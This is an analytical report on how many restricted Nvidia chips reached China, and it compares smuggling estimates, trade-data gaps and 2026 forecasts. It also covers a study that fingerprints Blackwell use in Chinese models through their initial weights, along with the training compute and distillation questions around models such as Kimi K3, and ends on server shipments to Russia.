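All the main estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, because a single multiplication with so many uncertain inputs would not show how far off the answer could be. The researcher gives each unknown quantity a range and decides which values within it are more likely. A computer then picks a random value for every quantity, calculates the total, and repeats the process. ChinaTalk did this 200,000 times for its estimate. The median is the middle result when the totals are sorted by size, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 5%.

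The interval therefore reflects only the uncertainty the researcher put into the model. If the true detection rate is 3% but the model rarely draws a value below 10%, running the model more times will not correct the error.

### The detection rate

No other input to the diversion estimate matters as much as the detection rate. A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro servers reached China, and half of the missing Megaspeed chips. These are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Together with the smaller cases, that makes about 191,000 H100e. Taking off 20% for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000, and at a detection rate of 25% the total is

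153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

The next table repeats the division for other rates.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 138% |
| 25% | 610,000 | 55% |
| 33% | 460,000 | 42% |
| 60% | 255,000 | 23% |
| 80% | 190,000 | 17% |

The full diversion model has a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone accounts for nearly all of the spread.

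At a rate of 25%, each chip on the list of allegations adds four to the total, so the estimate is sensitive to the weakest of the large cases. If Megaspeed proved that all of its missing chips were in a warehouse in Malaysia, the simplified total would drop from 610,000 to about 430,000.

Epoch AI based the 25% detection rate on an analogy with other financial crimes, citing rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace the earlier shipments. This is a fair argument, and the Supermicro case is an example, but nobody has measured a detection rate for chips. The report also gives two ranges for the rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The difference affects only the low end of the estimated total.

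Assuming a single detection rate for all cases is also crude. An order worth billions of dollars attracts more attention than a suitcase of chips, so journalists and prosecutors have probably found a larger share of the big schemes than of the small ones. If they had found every scheme as large as Supermicro's, multiplying that case by four would be a serious overestimate. But that case took more than two years to reach the courts, so some schemes from 2025 may still be under investigation.

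An allegation published since April suggests that the list was missing at least one big scheme. The Information reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips (H100s, H200s and some A100s) to China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The chips were reportedly worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify the report.

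The network allegedly included Megaspeed, which had imported fewer than 68,000 chips older than Blackwell by November 2025. If both figures are right, most of the 240,000 chips probably came through other companies. Some of the 240,000 may be the same chips as in the Supermicro or Singapore cases, and some may have arrived in 2026. If none overlapped and all had arrived by the end of 2025, the April list would have contained only a little over half of the capacity now alleged. A detection rate of 60% or 80% would then be impossible, and the true total would be well above the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

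### How combining the two estimates raises the median

The resale model produces a higher figure than the diversion model, with a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two and gave more weight to the diversion model, which draws on specific quantities from indictments. Despite that weighting, the combined estimate of 660,000 is closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000.

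This happens because the simulation averages a random result from one model with a random result from the other. Both models produce many moderate totals and a few enormous ones, and a single enormous total makes the average large. As an extreme example, suppose each model is equally likely to give 200, 500 or 2,000, so each has a median of 500. Five of the nine equally likely pairs include at least one 2,000, and their averages are 1,100 or more. The median of all nine averages is therefore 1,100.

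The effect is much milder in the real estimate. If both models' results follow a lognormal distribution, the usual skewed shape, and the weights are 60% and 40%, averaging gives a median of about 665,000 H100e and an interval from 280,000 to 1.6 million, almost exactly the published result. Pooling the two sets of results without averaging them would give a median of about 590,000. On these assumptions, averaging instead of pooling adds about 70,000 H100e to the headline figure.

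Averaging also makes the interval narrower than either model's. That would be justified if the two models' errors were unrelated, but the models share some evidence. William, Mike and a few other brokers appear on both lists, and some of the Supermicro servers may too. The interval should probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e. In its simulation, the total has about a 5% chance of being below 290,000, so "very likely" would be more accurate.

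### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), gives a median of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips provided 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range from 1% to 40%.

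Their model simulates two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and reexport them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order large quantities directly from server makers and send some on to China. The second route closely resembles what US authorities suspect Megaspeed of doing.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings for individual cards about 400. Together, the listings implied that around 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. A Chinese startup founder had independently guessed that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist consider the listings patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers can advertise the same server, and a dealer can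 advertise one he hopes to find after a customer pays.

ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. The median was 240,000 before the news of the Supermicro indictment, which raised the lowest plausible amount of smuggling and so increased the median by 30%.

The table compares the estimates year by year, using Epoch AI's reconstruction of the other two. The 90% intervals are in parentheses.

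| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

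The estimates are closer in number of chips than in H100e because they assume different mixes of chip types. For 2024, A100s, each worth 0.32 H100e, made up about a third of the chips in the CNAS model but only about 17% in Epoch AI's estimate. For 2025, Epoch AI's figures average 1.7 H100e per chip, which implies that nearly half were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's average 1.4, which implies about 30%. The two 2025 estimates differ by 168,000 H100e. Slightly more than half of that gap comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count, and the rest comes from the mix.

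The Financial Times investigation, the Supermicro indictment and the Megaspeed gap all suggest that Blackwells make up a large share of the smuggled chips. The allegation about 240,000 older chips suggests a smaller share, but it may mostly concern 2024.

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 is also slightly inconsistent, because it adds 312,000 and 140,000 and so counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as a full H100. With the 103,000 H100e in the table, the sum would be about 415,000. The interval is wider than the simulations justify, because its ends are also sums of the ends for the two years, and the two years are unlikely to both fall at the very bottom or both at the very top of their ranges.

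The two analyses also differ on how much of China's computing capacity comes from smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts the share at about a third. ChinaTalk puts it at 16% of a total of 2.8 million H100e, but that total includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without that rented capacity, the share is 25%.

The three estimates fall within each other's intervals, but this is less reassuring than it seems because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers and sales volumes from the CNAS model. All three draw on much the same newspaper investigations. If those reporters met unusually large or boastful dealers, all three estimates are too high.

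### The gap in the Malaysian trade data

Public trade records are valuable because they do not depend on indictments or interviews with dealers, but searching them for named chips turns up very little. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, about a thousandth of the roughly $14 billion that the 449,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 would have cost at Company-1's average price.

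China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, Epoch AI reported in September 2026. The two figures should cover the same goods, and Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with chip smuggling.

At $31,000 per chip, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, somewhat less than a quarter of the estimated total for those two years. That share is plausible for one route among several. Hardware from known cases could account for part of the $3.2 billion. Megaspeed's missing chips are worth perhaps $1.7 billion, and Earthmade's servers, which also allegedly passed through Malaysia, about $300 million. Even if all of this hardware had gone straight from Malaysia to China, more than $1 billion would remain unexplained.

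Smuggling could produce this pattern. Smugglers have good reason to hide servers from Malaysian officials, who cooperate with the United States, but less reason to hide them from Chinese officials, because reselling the chips inside China is legal. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that had been declared as electrical components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If the shipment had gone through, Malaysia would have recorded an export of components and China might have recorded an import of servers.

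Customs officers suspect the same syndicate of trying to move another 72 servers in June. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* values all seizures linked to the group, across at least five cases, at over $25 million. That is less than 1% of the gap in the trade data, although the seizures came later. The servers seized in October were worth about $400,000 each and those in June about $180,000, so they probably contained different chips. Malaysia has not named the models or the destination.

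There are innocent explanations for such a gap, and some of them can be large:

- Customs services generally record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a trader in Singapore or Hong Kong who resells them to China, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records no export to China.
- Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export statistics.
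- The two countries can classify the same goods differently. A server without its processors or memory may be a computer in one country and a part in the other.
- The figures cover servers in general, so some of the trade involves machines with no restricted chips at all.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. These effects are too small to explain a sixfold difference.

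The first of these is well known from trade in other goods. CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, points out that goods passing through Hong Kong traditionally pushed US figures for imports from China above China's own export figures. Malaysia's trade figures also differed widely from China's in many sectors long before any restrictions on AI chips. Malaysia's permit requirement began only in July 2025, so for most of the period smugglers had to worry mainly about leaving evidence for US investigators.

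Two-year totals cannot show whether smuggling or bookkeeping caused the gap. Monthly figures would help, because the H20 ban that began in April 2025 should have widened a gap caused by smuggling but not one caused by bookkeeping. The gap is consistent with an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips, but also with a much lower one, and it gives no information about shipments through Thailand, Taiwan or Indonesia.

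### Forecasts for 2026

Grunewald also forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 "B300-equivalents" in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to be H200s that Nvidia sold legally and 25% to be Huawei chips. The remaining 15% or so would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally outside China, which may appear to imply a collapse in smuggling.

These numbers look smaller than they are because each B300 is worth about 2.5 H100e. The total is 800,000 H100e. Grunewald's comparison supports this conversion. He wrote that the chips could train about six models the size of Grok 4 at once. That works out to 133,000 H100e per model, within the range of 110,000 to 190,000 given earlier for a three-month run.

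| Source of chips in 2026 | Share | B300-equivalents | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 60% | 192,000 | 480,000 |
| Huawei | 25% | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | 15% | 48,000 | 120,000 |

Smuggled chips would therefore come to less than 120,000 H100e, at most a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The 15% is a share of one year's additions and includes two kinds of illicit supply, so it is not comparable with the "third of China's compute" in Epoch AI's estimate, which is a share of everything China had accumulated by the end of 2025.

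The forecast already looks wrong about legal imports. It assumed roughly 480,000 H200s, far more than Nvidia appears to have delivered before it stopped shipping them. HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, a summary of an AFP report, attributes this to hurdles in the approval process and weak demand from Beijing. The forecast may also be far too low for Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026, more than four times Grunewald's figure.

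Both errors affect the market for smuggled chips. Without the H200s, Chinese companies had more reason to buy on the gray market than Grunewald probably expected. More Huawei chips would reduce that demand, at least for inference. Beijing discourages purchases of American chips but made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and officials often tolerate gray-market imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

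Epoch AI suggested in April that the exposure of several large operations could reduce the flow of smuggled chips. The Malaysian seizures show that attempts continued through October, but not how many succeeded.

There appears to be no public estimate of how many chips smugglers actually brought into China in 2026. Adding Grunewald's figure to Epoch AI's median would give a total of at most 780,000 H100e by the end of the year. If smuggling in 2026 matched 2025, the total would be about 1.1 million, roughly the capacity of Colossus 2. Forecasts in this field have a poor record. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, which is above the 200,000 at the top of the 95% interval that Grunewald and Aird gave in 2023.

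### Smuggled parts

These totals cover only Nvidia chips, so they exclude the foreign parts that Huawei obtains illicitly to build its own chips. An AI chip consists mainly of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the dies and supplies them with data. China has trouble making enough of either.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei used a company called Sophgo in 2024 to buy roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. A wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into chip dies. US rules barred TSMC from making such dies for Huawei. A later teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

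ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 499,000 H100 equivalents, as Chinese production, which is more than its estimate for all smuggled Nvidia chips. Many of those 910Cs may contain dies that Huawei obtained illegally, which makes it harder to separate domestic from smuggled capacity.

Chinese companies bought much of the foreign memory legally. They accumulated about 13 million stacks in late 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share by the end of 2026. In Epoch AI's model, smuggled memory added enough for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 (115,000 H100e) and will add enough for 80,000 chips of a newer type in 2026 (about 40,000 H100e).

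These figures are even less certain than the ones for Nvidia chips. They come from the monthly revenue of two Samsung memory distributors accused of smuggling. Epoch AI treated any revenue above the distributors' normal level as income from smuggling, converted it into memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigned 80% of the result to Huawei. Revenue can also rise for other reasons, and Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative".

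Even a huge increase in smuggled memory would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei could produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. If it also smuggled ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers provided, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

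The reason is that Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computation for each gigabyte of memory, and smuggled memory cannot change that. In 2028, Nvidia should have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, so the tenfold addition would bring the two companies roughly level in memory. Huawei would also need 11 times as many logic dies to go with the memory. Its Chinese manufacturer might not be able to make that many, in which case even 11% would be too high.

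## Chinese models that carry traces of Blackwell chips

The Chinese AI labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have allegedly trained recent models on a few thousand restricted Nvidia chips each. By Epoch AI's median estimate, that is at most about 1% of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. It is also roughly the number a single large broker can supply.

### The allegations against DeepSeek and Moonshot

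In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes the alleged route: the chips were installed in data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them, and after the servers passed inspection, they were dismantled and shipped to China. Inspectors would have seen real, installed machines, so this scheme needed no dummy servers.

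The report relies on six unnamed sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The number of chips is also uncertain. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives The Information's figure as about 2,000.

In February 2026, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. US officials also thought DeepSeek might try to erase the evidence, according to a secondhand summary, gentic.news' *DeepSeek's Blackwell Gambit*. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

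Moonshot, a startup with about 300 employees, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Within days Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused it of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using other GB300s in Thailand. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also describes chip purchases and rentals from foreign clouds.

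Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarizes a somewhat different account from The Information's sources. They said Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single one had enough Blackwells, and its engineers had to improve the connections between the separate data centers. Chinese cloud providers also operate abroad, so the chips could have been inside or outside China. But if the account is right, one of China's leading laboratories could not find a few thousand Blackwells in one place.

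### How starting weights identify a chip

None of these accusations came with technical evidence. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published such evidence. He examined the weights, or numerical parameters, that four companies had publicly released for six of their models.

Before training begins, software gives every weight a random-looking starting value. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, uses an algorithm called Philox to turn one number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers. The same seed and settings always produce the same sequence.

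To save time, PyTorch splits the work of filling in a model's billions of weights among parallel workers called threads. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 units for Hopper chips, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

The position of each random number depends on the number of threads. In DePue's simplified example, one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same three numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81. A real chip has up to 2,048 threads per processing unit, so one thread's numbers would be 270,336 positions apart on an H100 and 303,104 apart on a B200.

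Training changes most but not all of the starting values. A language model has a row of weights for each word fragment or symbol in its vocabulary. Some of these never occur in the training data, so their rows can stay unchanged. Other weights change but keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the results on weights he had kept out of the search. With that many attempts, some combinations will fit fairly well by luck. Using a statistical model, he estimated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

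### The tests on physical chips

The best evidence concerns DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of two models DeepSeek released in April 2026. DePue ran PyTorch on a B300 with the seed he had recovered and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. According to the Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), 16 of the other 24 rows were very similar, and training had partly altered the remaining eight.

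An H100 did not reproduce the V4-Flash rows. The result was reversed for DeepSeek-V3, an older model, where an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. DePue recovered the same seed from both models, so a change of seed cannot explain the difference.

Less survived in Kimi K3. DePue tested 13 preserved rows, and a rented GB200 reproduced all of them.

| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Test on a physical Blackwell |
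|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows identical |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | 13 of 13 rows matched |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | None reported |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

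DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Its result matched the disclosure every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. This is a good test of the method, though the test can only include models in which a recognizable pattern survived.

The only alternative DePue identified is a specially configured AMD MI300X. When he left only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units active, it produced the same layouts as a Blackwell. But AMD and Nvidia chips do some of the arithmetic slightly differently. Among the surviving V4-Flash values, 377 would have differed between the two makes, and 363 of these matched Nvidia and none matched AMD.

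This test did not settle the question for the other five models. DePue thinks AMD chips are very unlikely for these models, because the whole cluster that created the weights would have needed the same unusual setting. The argument is a little weaker for the four models with 152 units, since 152 is half of 304 and someone might split each AMD chip into two equal parts. But AMD's chip is also restricted from export to China, so using it would be no more legal.

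DePue published the study himself. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with the laboratories he examined. Soha's Vietnamese article *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites an analysis, dated two days after the study's publication, that found no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. The public code also lacked data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro.

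### Where the chips were and what else they did

Creating the starting weights is a tiny part of making a model, and a laboratory could do it on Blackwells and then train the model on other hardware. Claburn's *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls* quotes DePue's report as claiming that the four companies "are using that hardware to create their AI models". A more cautious passage of the report, quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, says the finding "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training".

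The inference is reasonable because, in the 24 models with disclosed hardware, the chips that created the starting weights matched those the developers had announced. A laboratory with only a few Blackwells would also have little reason to start training a large model on them and then move it to other chips.

The weights don't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the laboratory got access. Renting chips abroad, as Megaspeed's customers did, could explain all six models. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, far more than these models needed. Such rentals may have been legal at the time, so the study does not establish that anyone broke export controls.

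The type of chip weakly suggests rental abroad rather than smuggling. Four of the six models match the GB200 or GB300, which server makers typically sell in heavy racks of 72 chips, while most smuggling cases with known hardware involve ordinary eight-chip servers. But Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers as well as renting them, and The Vanguard reports that B300s have turned up on China Telecom's network, so at least some Blackwells appear to be inside China.

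A model without Blackwell traces may still have used restricted chips. The newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper, but the H800, H100 and H200 all have the same layout. The method therefore can't distinguish the H800s that Nvidia sold legally in 2023 from smuggled H100s. It also doesn't work on models whose weights are private.

DePue found no recognizable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model. DeepSeek may have removed the evidence, as US officials predicted, or changed how it creates its starting weights.

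### How many chips and how much computation

DePue estimated the number of chips from each model's size and the amount of training data. For V4-Flash, he estimated 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells running for six to eight weeks at 35% utilization, with a possible range of 250 to 4,500. For the larger models, the Russian article gives his estimates as 3,000 chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 4,500 for Kimi K3. It gives about 12,000 for the five largest runs together.

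Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the six models probably took only five full training runs. In that case, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash would together account for the remaining 3,000 to 3,500 chips. The Vanguard reports that DePue's group is not confident in any of these counts.

The study's cost estimates roughly match its chip counts for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Financial Express reports that some of the clusters would have cost roughly $200 million to $300 million each, at about $70,000 per GPU, which works out to about 2,900 to 4,300 chips per cluster.

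The runs for Kimi K3 and V4-Pro would have taken two to three months. Suppose that K3 used 4,500 GB200s for 75 days, or 6.48 million seconds. Each chip performs at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so at 35% utilization the run comes to

4,500 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 6.48 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about a twentieth of its estimate for Grok 4. The table applies the same method to the two DeepSeek models, using the middle of DePue's range for V4-Flash.

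| Model | Assumed chips and time | FLOP | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,250 B200s, 49 days | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,000 GB200s, 75 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.4% |
| GPT-4 | Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 4,500 GB200s, 75 days | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5% |
| Grok 4 | Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

If Moonshot used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the K3 figure could double to a tenth of Grok 4. If the slow connections between its data centers cut utilization to 20%, the figure would fall to 3% of Grok 4. The chip count is the larger source of uncertainty. The top of DePue's range for V4-Flash is 3.6 times the number in the table, but an error that large would still leave K3 below a fifth of Grok 4.

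The 4,500 chips equal about 11,000 H100e, or 1% of Colossus 2. All five runs together would need 30,000 H100e, less than 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If its sales matched the mix of chips Epoch AI assumes, the reseller Gate of the Era alone sold more than 5,000 B200s in about three months of 2025. The known gray market could therefore have supplied a 4,500-chip run, though it may not have supplied these runs.

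### How far the models trail the frontier

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any Chinese model at its release, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*. Analysts often say that illicit chips can support only smaller models, a claim that holds up better if "smaller" refers to training computation rather than parameter count.

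Early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that in coding sessions it matched "the best public models from Q1 2026". K3 came out in mid-July, so by his judgment it was roughly four to six months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and Moonshot has released K3.1-Pro, so the gap may have changed.

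A lag of a few months is much less than the difference in computation would suggest. Grok 4 appeared a year before K3 and probably used about 20 times as much computation, but Ball considered K3 equal to the leading models of early 2026, which were well ahead of Grok 4. The controls and the chip shortage have evidently not kept Chinese labs several years behind.

### Efficiency and learning from stronger models

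K3 needed so little computation partly because it activates only a small fraction of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the amount of computation depends mainly on how many parameters are active. Bloomberg's figures in Business Standard show K3 with a record ratio of total to active parameters. NVIDIA gives exact numbers for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 33 times as much computation to train on the same data.

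Further training of a finished model can also add a great deal. In July 2026 DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same architecture and size. Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, reports DeepSeek's claim that the update substantially outperformed the preview version of the much larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks. DePue's counts cover only the final training runs and may leave out much of this later work, so the FLOP figures above probably understate each model's total training compute.

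The other common explanation is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models on a large scale to develop K3. In a report listed in the writer Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million conversations through over 24,000 accounts. If that total includes MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, the other two companies account for roughly three million.

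Three million conversations are a small amount of text for a language model. If each averages 5,000 tokens, they total 15 billion tokens. The estimates for the two DeepSeek models imply training on 50 to 60 trillion tokens, using the standard rule of about six operations per active parameter for each token. The conversations would be about 0.03% of that.

But these conversations may be more valuable than the amount of text suggests. A laboratory would use them in the later stages of training, where a small set of good examples can teach a model how to work through a coding task. They also save the cost of producing equally good examples, which a weaker model might not be able to produce at all.

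Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Dylan Patel, founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, credited a talented team and strong research, which he thought made up for much of the shortage of computing power. He also pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs abroad. Nobody outside Moonshot can currently say how much each factor contributed, because that would require training the same model without the distilled data.

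### Experiments and inference

A laboratory that uses 4,500 chips for a final run also needs computing for the research around it. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of spending on research computing. If Moonshot's share was in that range, it needed the equivalent of 4,000 to 10,000 Blackwells running all year for K3 and the related research. DePue's report also suggests that the laboratories' total spending on restricted GPUs is in the billions of dollars.

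A laboratory with fewer chips has to try fewer ideas or test them at a smaller scale. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote in October 2025 that Chinese technology companies had repeatedly named the chip shortage as their greatest bottleneck. It put US AI supercomputing capacity at about five times China's. Domestic chips have not yet solved the problem. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that the laboratories still relied on Nvidia while exploring Chinese alternatives.

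The shortage is even more visible in inference. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than twice what an eight-chip H100 server has. It would take three such servers just to hold the model, and Moonshot recommends connecting at least 64 chips. A typical smuggled shipment in the C4ADS data was a single server, which could not run the model.

Moonshot serves K3 largely on H20s, and demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours of the launch. Large servers with Chinese chips were an alternative, but customers reportedly waited up to six months for them. A year earlier, Moonshot had already acknowledged complaints that Kimi K2 was extremely slow, and DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar problems, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

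Slow service also limits how capable a model is in practice, because current models do better when they use more computation to reason before answering. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists scores from about 8% to 38% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, across the V4 models and their settings. A company short of inference chips may have to ration the settings that give the best results.

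Publishing K3's weights eases part of the shortage, because companies outside China can download the model and run it on Nvidia chips they bought legally, even when Moonshot has no spare capacity. But this doesn't help Moonshot train its next model. Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company wants more Blackwells for a significantly larger successor. If K4 needed five times as much computation as K3, training it would take about 22,500 chips for 75 days, or the original 4,500 for a little over a year. That would be about a quarter of the computation that went into Grok 4.

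## Russia, Iran and North Korea as buyers of restricted chips

An Indian drug company shipped servers with about 8,900 advanced AI chips to Russia in five months of 2024, according to trade data. That appears to be the largest documented lot to reach a sanctioned country other than China. Its computing capacity is close to that of the clusters used to train recent Chinese models, but no comparable Russian model has appeared. There is much less public evidence about Iran and North Korea.

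### The Shreya servers

Bloomberg Law's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024) identified the exporter as the Mumbai company Shreya Life Sciences. From April to August 2024, the company sent Russia 1,111 PowerEdge XE9680s, Dell's most advanced servers at the time. The full article, which The Edge Malaysia (2024) republished, puts their value at $300 million and names two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S LLC, as the importers.

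An XE9680 server holds eight GPUs, so 1,111 of them would contain 8,888. Bloomberg had specifications for 998 of the servers, all listing H100s, for a total of 7,984 chips. The other 113 may have held different chips, because Dell sold the model with either Nvidia or AMD processors.

The average price was $260,000 per server, or $32,500 per chip. That is slightly less than the price in the Earthmade order and well below the roughly $50,000 per chip that brokers charged in China. If the declared prices are genuine, the Russian importers paid little or no premium for smuggled goods, though they may have charged their own customers more.

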